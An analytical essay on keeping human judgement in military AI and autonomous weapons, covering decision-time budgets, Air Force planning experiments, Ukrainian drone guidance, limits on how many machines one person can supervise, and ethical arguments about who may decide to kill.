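The time a person has to decide depends on distance as well as speed. If a car turns a corner 150 metres from a checkpoint at 20 metres per second and has to be stopped 50 metres away, the guards have five seconds. They can gain more time with barriers and warning signs, which slow the car and make the driver's intentions clearer. The extra time is useful because it is much harder to tell whether a driver is an attacker than whether a fast object in the sky is a missile.

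In an attack, the force usually sets much of the pace itself, because a target such as a building will still be there in an hour. If a headquarters decides to strike 100 buildings a day instead of 20 with the same staff, it cuts the time for each decision to a fifth without any pressure from the enemy. When analysts get only seconds per target, as in the Israeli bombing of Gaza, the same question arises of whether the enemy or the force set the pace. A useful test is to ask what would be lost by waiting another minute. A ship under attack could be sunk, but waiting to strike a building may lose nothing, and in that case the force can give people more time to decide by slowing down.

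Some targets fall in between. A mobile missile launcher may drive away in twenty minutes, and if an aircraft needs ten minutes to reach it, the headquarters has ten minutes to plan and approve the strike. The enemy does impose a limit in this case, but it is minutes long, and a force that misses it loses the chance to strike the launcher rather than losing a ship.

### The argument that an opponent's automation forces one's own

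Many officers think militaries are losing the ability to choose their own pace. They argue that an opponent that automates will attack faster and in greater numbers, and that a side that keeps people at every step will respond too late. In their view, that side must therefore automate too, whether or not it wants to. The US Air Force public affairs writer Deb Henley opens *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* with the premise that American forces must decide "faster than any adversary". Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, warn that a side that falls behind in this competition may never catch up.

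The argument is strongest for defence against missiles. If an opponent's software makes forty missiles arrive in the same ten seconds, no staff of ordinary size can approve forty shots in that time. Scharre accepts that an opponent's autonomous weapons could make forces want supervised automatic fire in more situations, but he denies that this generally requires them to give up human approval. Homing missiles already steer themselves, so a person who only authorises the target may add little delay. If a strike takes thirty minutes from order to impact, a minute of human thought lengthens it by about 3 per cent.

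The value of deciding faster therefore depends largely on whether the human decision is what delays the operation. An opponent that plans in eight seconds still has missiles that fly at the same speed. It gains only if it can use the plans to launch more attacks, or better coordinated ones, which also takes aircraft, fuel and ammunition.

The main reply to the argument is that speed creates its own dangers. Barry and colleagues, who want the United States to adopt AI quickly, concede that a faster tempo raises the risk of unintended escalation. Leaders who believe that the first to move will win may use force early, or adopt a posture that frightens the other side into doing so. Automated systems could also provoke each other. Suppose two opposing patrol drones can each return fire in self-defence, and one mistakes a decoy flare for a shot. Both drones would be following their rules, and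 the exchange could spread to nearby ships before either commander knew of the first shot. The War College writers would accept machine-led work in fast tactical fighting but keep people at the centre of strategic decisions. That division is hard to maintain if, as they also say, the actions of a single squad can have strategic effects.

The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Scharre relates that, according to the official US report, an automated program sold in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and high-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another. Other investigators dispute this account. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers point to several causes acting together. Investigators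 agree that automated trading at least made the fall worse. People were supervising the market throughout but were too slow to prevent the crash.

War differs from the stock market in ways that could make a cascade of machine errors more or less serious than the crash. Regulators responded to the crash with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices drop too fast, and on one day in August 2015 these tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that war has no referee who can call a halt, so each force would have to build its own circuit breakers. The loss of a ship also can't be reversed the way a fall in share prices can. On the other hand, trading programs share one marketplace and can exchange thousands of orders a second, while weapons interact only through their sensors, have to travel and run out of ammunition. A military cascade might therefore be slower and smaller than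 the crash, but with worse consequences for each mistake. The crash makes it plausible that interacting systems can act faster than their supervisors can respond, but it can't be used to estimate how likely this is in war.

### Measured gains in planning speed

The best-documented attempts to speed up military decisions with AI are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these two-week experiments in Las Vegas, software teams build tools that propose plans, and military staff try the tools in simulated battles, with people making the decisions.

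In the first experiment, in April 2025, a US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the staff made decisions seven times faster with AI and produced three times as many valid solutions. The Air Force described the machines' errors as "on par with human error". Since the run with AI came second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

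DASH 2, in July 2025, concerned choosing a weapon for a given target. Major General Robert Claude said that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about sixteen minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference per plan. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that recommendations came sixteen times faster, with thirty times as many solutions. The size of the speed advantage evidently depends on what one counts, and a figure for machine output leaves out the time people spend checking it.

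Some of that output was wrong. Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people do, but only about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid. He said a single correction would have raised that figure above 90 per cent. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Such a plan would look sensible to someone who did not consider the weather.

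Checking can use up most of the time saved. If a person spends one minute on each of Claude's ten plans, the process takes a little over ten minutes instead of sixteen. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems in an hour. A person checking one tool's solutions in the same amount of time would have less than 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their solutions, so an officer could spend a minute on each of the top three for each problem, but would then be relying on the software to have ranked the right three highest.

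The third experiment, in September 2025, compared plans made by AI tools with plans made by people. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools generated plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Ohlund listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the staff unfamiliar problems, about twenty pages of new material and an hour under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data for it beforehand. Generating plans is one of thirteen steps towards an order that a force can carry out, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The simulation also left out most of the weather,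 which had caused problems for the software in DASH 2.

Even so, people working alone cannot be assumed to be the safe option, since hurried staff with unfamiliar problems got more than half their plans wrong. The earlier claims that machine errors were "on par" with human ones are also less reassuring if the human standard was low. The experiment measured only whether a plan would work, and a plan that works can still kill more civilians than the target justifies.

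In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool. The first identified what could be done about a target, the second chose the weapons and the third built the plan around them. A captain quoted by Henley said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, published that July while the analysis was still under way, gives no error rates. Error rates will matter more when tools are chained. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 91% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the chain is right about 73% of the time.

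The captain's remark also shows that the saved time went into more tasks, though it could have gone into judgement. With the launcher that drives away in twenty minutes, a staff that needs 19 minutes to plan is too late, while one that gets a plan in under a minute has about nine minutes left to check it and find out who else is nearby. Fast planning can therefore give the moral agent more time, provided the commander does not use it to take on more targets. Ohlund has since said, in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time".

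### Choices when the budget is too short

When the threat actually sets the pace and T is shorter than the time a person needs to decide, a force has four remaining options, which it can combine.

A commander can decide before the attack what the system may shoot at, and for how long. The ship's captain might authorise automatic fire at anything that approaches from the north faster than 600 metres per second during the next twenty minutes. The captain then has several minutes to judge the situation, instead of eight seconds to judge an object. This approach fails if the situation changes and nobody withdraws the permission.

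**Narrowing the area and the target types.** The captain's speed limit identifies missiles and also excludes airliners and helicopters, which nobody wants to hit by mistake. It leaves slower threats to a person, who has time to decide about them. The illustrative time budget is about 18 seconds for a threat moving at 600 metres per second, and longer for slower ones. The same gun can therefore require approval before firing at slow objects and fire automatically at fast ones. An enemy who learns of the limit may send many slow drones at once, so the crew needs a second rule based on the number of threats.

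Adding sensors or people can give each operator more time to decide. Against the fast missile, each extra second of decision time requires another 850 metres of detection range. Placing a radar 10 km further out would raise the decision time from 8 seconds to about 20. Letting the interceptor meet the missile at 3 km instead of 5 would raise it to nearly 14 seconds, but would leave less time for a second shot. More operators help only when several missiles arrive at once. Against four fast missiles, four people have 8 seconds each instead of the 2 seconds per missile that one person would have, provided they each take a different missile. Adding more than four people would not increase the 8 seconds.

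The force can accept a system in which the operator only supervises. An operator who has 8 seconds to decide but needs 10.5 will be too late to stop a mistaken first shot. The force should state this limit when it approves the system, and should not count the supervisor as a check on every engagement. It then has to weigh the damage the weapon could do against the harm from missiles that would get through without it.

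## Deciding what the operator still does and how many machines one person can supervise

The essential operator is the easiest of the three roles to automate, partly because success is easy to measure. A force can count how often a weapon hits the chosen target with and without a person at the controls. It should keep a person in this role only if that makes engagements more accurate under the conditions it expects. It needs to test each task separately, because a person may be better than software at telling a tank from a decoy but worse at steering a weapon towards the tank.

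Suppose a drone pilot hits 60 per cent of targets over a clear radio link and 10 per cent under jamming, while guidance software on the drone hits 50 per cent either way. If the enemy jams one attack in ten, the pilot hits 55 per cent overall, more than the software. If the enemy jams half of the attacks, the pilot hits only 35 per cent. The force would then do best to let the pilot steer while the link holds and the software take over when it fails, which gives 55 per cent. A trial without jamming would show only that the pilot hits more targets than the software.

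Small differences also take many attacks to detect. A force would need roughly 1,600 attacks with each arrangement to have a four-in-five chance of telling a 55 per cent hit rate from a 50 per cent one. About ten with each would be enough to tell 80 per cent from 20 per cent.

### Steering a weapon to its target

The weapons officer over Serbia steered the AGM-130 by hand until it hit the ground. With a laser-guided bomb, someone only has to keep a laser spot on the target, and the bomb steers towards the reflection. With a heat-seeking missile, the pilot chooses a target, waits for the missile's sensor to lock on, and fires. Scharre expected automation to take over many more operator tasks, often with better accuracy, but thought people would be far harder to replace as moral agents and failsafes.

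The war in Ukraine brought hand steering back on a large scale. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches video from the drone's camera and flies it into the target, much as the weapons officer did. The drones are cheap, but they depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most FPV units were hitting only 30 to 50 per cent of their targets, and that new pilots might hit as few as 10 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The official mainly blamed jamming and predicted that drones with AI could reach about 80 per cent.

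The usual remedy is to automate only the last part of the flight. The pilot flies towards the target by hand and locks on to an object on the screen. A computer on the drone then tracks that object on camera and steers towards it without the link. Kyiv Independent compares this to focus tracking in a digital camera. 24 Канал reported in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that by August 2026, Ukrainian drones were finishing attacks after jamming had cut off their operators.

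Longer-range drones also have to find their way without satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images. They too switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach.

Pilots say some attacks would fail without the software. One with the call sign Mex told Reuters in November 2025 that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, makes such guidance systems, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent. At that rate, the brigade would need five drones for every four hits, down from twenty.

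This figure is the manufacturer's preliminary result from a single brigade, and better pilots or easier targets could explain part of it. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground. A force that expects to attack parked vehicles under heavy jamming has good reason to automate the final part of the flight, but one that expects to chase moving trucks should test the software on them first.

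Pilots still did most of the flying in 2026. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that people fly by hand while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last part of the flight. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and adapt the software to new surroundings.

Choosing the target is harder to automate than following it, but software has begun to help. A soldier quoted in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* said the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away and draw a box around it before the pilot has seen anything. However, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses dummy targets as a defence against AI guidance at a time when jamming may be losing its effect. If dummies fool the software more often than they fool a pilot, the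 pilot will still be needed to identify targets after handing over the steering.

Automatic guidance also changes what happens when the link fails. A hand-steered drone that loses its link usually misses, but a drone with a lock carries on and hits the wrong object as reliably as the right one. If the drone flies at 25 metres per second and the pilot locks on from 500 metres, nobody may be able to call off the attack for up to 20 seconds. The crew over Serbia recognised the church 12 seconds before impact. Under jamming, a drone pilot would have had no link by then, so the lock has to count as the final decision to attack.

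### Whether people and machines together beat either alone

Scharre bases his claim that centaur teams beat people or machines alone on a form of chess in which players consult computers. The world champion Garry Kasparov started it after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The computer catches blunders and finds moves the human has missed. The human sets the strategy, directs the computer's search towards promising moves and chooses a move when programs suggest different ones.

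Scharre took his caveat about fast games from the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested in 2013 that the turning point for such teams might be approaching. Scharre compared fast chess to an attack by many missiles at once. The centaur argument is therefore weakest for fast attacks of this kind, which also create the most pressure to automate.

Chess programs have become much stronger since then. The closest thing to centaur chess still played is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and many events allow computers. Nearly all of its top-level games now end in draws. Either the humans add very little, or both sides play so well that a small advantage is no longer enough to win.

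However, people may be able to add more in war than in chess. A chess program never faces new or disguised pieces, but an enemy can change its vehicles, camouflage and jamming within weeks, and a person may notice the change before anyone has updated the software.

Experiments with people and AI on other tasks give more direct evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The paper put the resulting 370 comparisons on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

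People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, a user who already knew which was better would have done best to rely on that one alone.

The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both effects with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

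| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who are bad at detecting fake reviews are also bad at recognising which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they sometimes overrule correct ones. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Many militaries picture a human in the loop the same way.

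Most of these experiments used AI that predates today's models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all with generative AI. They found the same pattern across 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence.

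An army that compares its old crews with crews using AI makes the same omission. Azhnyuk's 80 per cent comes from such a comparison, which shows that pilots do better with the software but not whether they still improve its aim in the final seconds. A force can test this with three groups: the pilot steering alone, the software steering after the lock, and the software steering with the pilot free to correct it.

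The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work. This evidence is weaker, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to settle the matter. Still, the finding fits the Ukrainian practice of having the pilot choose the target and the software follow it. It is also a reason not to let the pilot nudge the controls after the lock if the software steers better.

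These findings are not a reason to remove people from weapons altogether. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the experiments measured things such as accuracy and speed, but not whether anyone had judged an attack to be right. Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If a person's mistaken corrections lose a force four hits in a hundred but the person also prevents one attack on a hospital, a commander could reasonably accept the lower score. The force should then record that it keeps the person as a moral agent or failsafe, and give them a way to abort the attack instead of a joystick.

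### How many machines one person can supervise

Once software does the steering, one person can look after several machines. The standard estimate of how many is called fan-out:

machines = NT/IT + 1

NT is the neglect time, which *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* defines as how long a person can expect to ignore a machine before its performance falls below a set threshold. IT is the interaction time, how long the person needs to bring its performance back up. Each machine therefore needs IT seconds of attention in every NT + IT seconds, a share that Olsen and Goodrich call its attention demand in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. The formula follows from this share. If each machine takes a quarter of the person's time, the person can handle four machines.

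For a drone that can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the formula gives 60/20 + 1 = 4 drones. The operator spends 20 seconds on each drone in turn and returns to the first just as it needs attention again. If the operator must also make a moral judgement about a possible target each time, and the interaction takes 60 seconds, the number halves to 60/60 + 1 = 2.

Four is also a best case, because it assumes that the drones need help at perfectly regular intervals. In practice two will sometimes need it at once, and one has to wait. Suppose both times vary at random around the same averages of 60 and 20 seconds, following the exponential distribution common in queueing theory, and the operator helps the drones in the order in which they ask:

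| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator starts to help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 65% | 12 seconds |
| 4 | 79% | 21 seconds |

With four drones, each request waits about 21 seconds on average, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. Adding a fifth drone to use that idle time would lengthen the average wait to 32 seconds. If the force can tolerate an average wait of only 10 seconds, the right number of drones is two.

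*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the largest useful team is always at least as big as fan-out, because it uses a different standard of usefulness. The study simulated robots surveying an area, where a waiting robot does no harm. In the example above, a fifth drone would raise the average number flying usefully at any moment from about 2.4 to 2.7. The study also found that the robots covered the area much faster when the operator did not help them in order of arrival.

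An armed drone may fly well for 60 seconds without attention, but if it is heading for the wrong building, the supervisor may have only 10 seconds to stop it. When the supervisor acts as a failsafe, neglect time has to end at the point where a mistake becomes irreversible, which can be long before the drone's flying deteriorates. An assessor should therefore calculate how many drones the person can supervise in each role they fill, and use the smallest number.

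### One commander and more than a hundred robots

The largest published test of one person with many machines comes from OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. At its final exercise, in November 2021, teams sent swarms of small robots into a mock town at Fort Campbell to search buildings, disable bombs and secure a target. One team's swarm had up to 139 drones, 44 ground vehicles and 100 simulated vehicles. Its operator wore a virtual-reality headset and commanded the swarm from a nearby building, unable to see the town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

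Adams told Oregon State University that the commander chose a "play" and made minor adjustments, like a quarterback in American football. The commander did not drive the robots. If the commander ordered a search of a building, software chose nearby robots with the right cameras and planned their routes, and the robots swapped places when their batteries ran low. The commander's workload therefore depended mainly on the number of orders, and adding robots to a play took little extra effort.

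Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates reached what they classed as overload, which amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours of work. The overload may well have come when commanders were needed most. On the day distinguished visitors came to watch, one commander issued fourteen orders in about a minute.

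The figure probably reflects these two commanders more than soldiers in general, because both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. They expected watching the display to be a main part of the job. Other team members changed batteries and monitored safety.

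The commanders' accounts of when the work became too much are more useful to a designer. One felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose robots and had to pick them one by one. In one case he had to launch only simulated drones from an area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people nearby. In another, network trouble put the display at least half a minute behind, and he said the team was "flying blind". One person could manage the swarm while the automation and the network worked, but the number of robots mattered again when they failed. This is a problem because the commander is also supposed to be the failsafe.

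A low workload can also mean that the person has little influence. The same commander found prepared mission plans fairly undemanding because he had no real way to change a plan once it was running. He was very anxious at the start, when one wrong signal could do serious damage. An assessor of such a system should record both how busy the commander is and what the commander can still change.

Adding a second commander had mixed results. On one shift, the two divided the town between them. One found the work easier, but the other found it harder because he had to tell his colleague what he was doing and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary.

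The exercise also left out most of the moral agent's work. Printed markers represented enemies, bombs and civilians, and the robots' software could read them reliably, so nobody had to decide whether a figure in a doorway was a fighter. If each such decision took a minute and each of twenty robots found a possible enemy every ten minutes, the robots would create two minutes of work every minute.

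### Uncrewed wingmen

Fighter pilots will have to supervise their machines while flying an aircraft themselves. The US Air Force calls its loyal wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command a single MQ-20 drone over Nevada (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). A year later, another F-22 pilot did the same with a YFQ-44A, one of the two designs the service has since ordered into production (D'Urso, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, 2026). The pilot gave it high-level directives (Stassis, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, 2026) and left the flying to the drone.

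Both flights paired one pilot with one drone and showed that a pilot can pass orders from the cockpit. The Air Force has not said how many drones it expects one pilot to manage. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that earlier proposals ranged from three to eight.

The fan-out formula shows roughly how long each drone would have to operate unattended for one pilot to manage those numbers. If the pilot can spare half of their attention from their own aircraft and each interaction takes 20 seconds, managing three drones requires leaving each one alone for 100 seconds at a time. Managing eight requires 300 seconds, or five minutes, and queues would raise both figures. A drone flying in formation could plausibly be left alone for five minutes, but one that needs permission to fire during an air battle hardly could.

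At a conference in December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors are connected. He wants an interface as simple as a phone's, so that decisions about where to point and what to shoot become largely intuitive. That would shorten IT and raise the number of drones one person can supervise. But Sharkey warned against deciding intuitively whom to kill. An order to fire may need a screen that slows the pilot down, even if a simple screen suits an order to move left.

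The US Air Force stressed that it was retaining human oversight of weapon release when a YFQ-44A launched a missile at a digital target in a July 2026 test. It plans to have at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032. Before then, exercises will have to establish how many release decisions a pilot can make properly in a minute, which may limit the size of the team more than the flying does.

### What removing the operator costs

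People who stop doing a task get worse at it. If a pilot makes 200 attacks a year and software takes over the steering in 95 per cent of them, the pilot steers by hand ten times a year. Those will tend to be the attacks in which the software has failed, so pilots will be out of practice when they face the hardest cases. The low hit rates of new FPV pilots in 2024 suggest how much practice can matter under jamming, though they do not measure how fast an experienced pilot's skill declines. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments on human-AI teams do not establish how working with AI affects skills over time.

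A force should list manual control as a backup only if its pilots regularly practice attacks by hand, in training or a simulator, and it should count that practice as a cost of automation. Pilots who have spent two years watching the software steer are not a real backup, even if they still have the controls.

The operator also loses continuous sight of the target. A pilot who steers one drone watches its video the whole way. With four drones on the schedule of 60 and 20 seconds, the same pilot may not have seen a given drone's video for a minute. At 25 metres per second, the drone has travelled 1.5 kilometres in that time, and a street that was empty may have people in it. Supervisors can also lose track of what a machine is doing even when its video is in front of them. The specification therefore needs a separate entry for the remaining human roles, stating what the person must see, how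 recent it must be and how late they can still abort.

Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming while keeping the pilot in control for the final seconds. They trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands and that an enemy cannot jam. The pilot can see the target and turn away until the moment of impact, as the crew did over Serbia. Bohdan, the pilot who found AI targeting unfinished, expected these drones to become more common. However, the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

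## Deciding which moral judgements stay with a person

A force can test whether software steers a weapon better than a pilot by counting hits, but it has no comparable measure for moral judgements. People disagree about which judgements were right, and the record of an attack that nobody should have made can look like that of any other successful strike. To decide which judgements should stay with a person, a force has to examine what each judgement involves and what it would lose by giving that judgement to a machine.

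### Four judgements about a target

Before an attack on people, or on something with people near it, somebody may have to answer four questions:

- Is this a lawful target?
- Would the expected harm to civilians be excessive compared with the military gain?
- Is the person surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight?
- If the attack would be lawful, is it still wrong?

Software can often recognise military equipment by its shape and heat signature, but this is not always enough to tell whether the equipment is a lawful target. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) points out that men in many war zones carry guns as a matter of honour, and that a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on.

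Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on facts that a camera cannot show. Sparrow's list of relevant facts includes the advantage of destroying the target, the other ways of achieving that advantage, and the chance of another opportunity. Suppose a strike on a garage is expected to kill six civilians who live above it. Their deaths might not be excessive if the garage holds a rocket launcher about to fire on a city. They would be much harder to justify if it holds an army truck that will be alone on an open road the next morning.

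People usually signal surrender through an action, such as raising their hands. Wounds are harder to assess, because somebody has to decide whether an injured soldier is still a threat.

In a lecture covered by Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Scharre, a former Army Ranger, gave an example of a shot that would have been lawful but wrong. His team was looking for Taliban fighters on the Afghan border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six circled their position with a herd of goats. They soon realised that she was reporting their location by radio. As Scharre reads the rules of war, she counted as an enemy combatant and the team could have shot her, but they never treated that as an option. He thinks a robot that followed the rules of war would have fired.

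A force can write rules for the kinds of mercy it has already thought of, but it needs a person to judge the other cases. After hearing this girl's story, a programmer could easily think of a rule against shooting young children, which would have saved her. But the next case might be an old man whom fighters have forced to carry their ammunition. Sparing the girl was also risky, because her report could have brought fighters to the team. Whoever declines a lawful shot may be risking their comrades' lives, so they need the authority to take that risk.

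### Dignity and what the public thinks

Amoroso and Tamburrini's dignity argument requires a human intention behind each killing. The international lawyer Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), quotes a stricter version from Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings. Heyns held that a human must "decide afresh" each time whether to use deadly force, even if a machine would be more accurate, because a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision.

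Sparrow tries to explain this with an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war, people must treat those they attack as persons. A soldier who checks whether a man is a fighter or a civilian treats him as a person, because the soldier accepts that he may have a right not to be attacked. If a weapon selects the man as a target by itself, nobody seems to have considered him.

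Sparrow then identifies the weak point in this argument. The autonomous weapon may be only a tool, in which case the officer who launched it does the killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away does not know who is there either, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If an officer can use those weapons and still respect the enemy, the same may be true of an autonomous weapon.

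Sparrow therefore appeals to convention instead. What counts as mistreating a corpse depends partly on shared beliefs, but mistreating one is still a real wrong. He thinks killing by robot is similar. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to it, and takes this to mean that most people think it treats human beings like vermin.

The argument now depends on what the public believes, and newer evidence is less clear. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

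That defence system received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Among the lethal uses, people gave the highest ratings to software that only identifies possible targets for air strikes. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions rated the autonomous system lower. But people's expectations of AI's benefits to society predicted their ratings more than four times as strongly as this objection did.

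These results show unease about autonomous killing, but hardly the general revulsion that Sparrow's argument depends on. Given these results, relying on convention would also have the odd consequence that the same weapon could be disrespectful in Britain and acceptable in China. The survey did not directly test his view, because it did not ask about respect, and "enemy units" may have made people think of tanks rather than people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that objections of principle would have influenced the ratings more if the question had described a weapon built for attack. They did not survey Ukraine or any other country where people live with these weapons.

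Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, base their argument on what soldiers owe one another. On their account, people who join an armed force give up their right not to be attacked in return for permission to attack enemy soldiers, but they give up that right only to beings who understand what a life is worth and could choose to spare it. They argue that a robot therefore cannot hold this permission, so a commander cannot pass it on to one.

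This explains why a soldier might accept the risk of an enemy sniper and still resent being hunted by a machine. It does not cover conscripts, who never consented and whose case Skerker and colleagues set aside. It also faces Sparrow's problem about tools, because an officer who kills with a robot does hold the permission. The dignity arguments are therefore most convincing for weapons so independent that it would be strange to call the officer the killer. They give little reason to object to a weapon that attacks a specific person an officer has chosen.

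### Responsibility and mercy

Skerker and colleagues set out an earlier argument about responsibility, which Sparrow made in 2007. A force may wage war only if we can justly hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes. With a sufficiently autonomous weapon, we could not justly blame the programmer, the commander or the machine, and there is nobody else to blame. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

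Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is still responsible for what it does. Filler compares the commander to a US Navy captain whose ship has a negligent collision while the captain is asleep. The navy removes the captain because a captain answers for how the crew works in their absence. In Filler's view, any gap in accountability exists because institutions choose to leave one.

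The comparison with a sleeping captain supports dismissal but not criminal punishment, because the captain has neither the intent nor the knowledge that a conviction usually requires. A force can always name an officer who will lose their job over a machine's mistake, but naming them doesn't make them guilty of a war crime. Heller replies that this gap in criminal liability already exists, since a soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake commits no war crime either, and that it matters only if autonomous weapons widen it. Bo (2025) answers in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that lawyers should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. She wants accountability to cover the errors of the whole system of people and machines.

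The argument from mercy is that only a human can choose to spare someone. Scharre's story supports it, but a person who can feel pity can also feel fear, anger and a wish for revenge. Skerker and colleagues notice the same problem with the claim that soldiers should kill only for the right reasons. A machine has no reasons of its own, so it cannot kill for right or wrong ones. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, that lack of reasons would count in the machine's favour. The practical value of mercy therefore depends on how soldiers actually behave.

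### Heller's case against the idealised soldier

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and always acts as intended. Psychologists have found that people judge by stereotypes and cling to first impressions, and that stress and lack of sleep, both common in combat, make their decisions worse. Heller concludes that machines will eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

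A US officer's account fits Heller's description of soldiers, though the officer draws the opposite conclusion. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an October essay for the Modern War Institute, describes leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon had been fighting for twenty hours and had climbed to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking them and closing in. Ramos's snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

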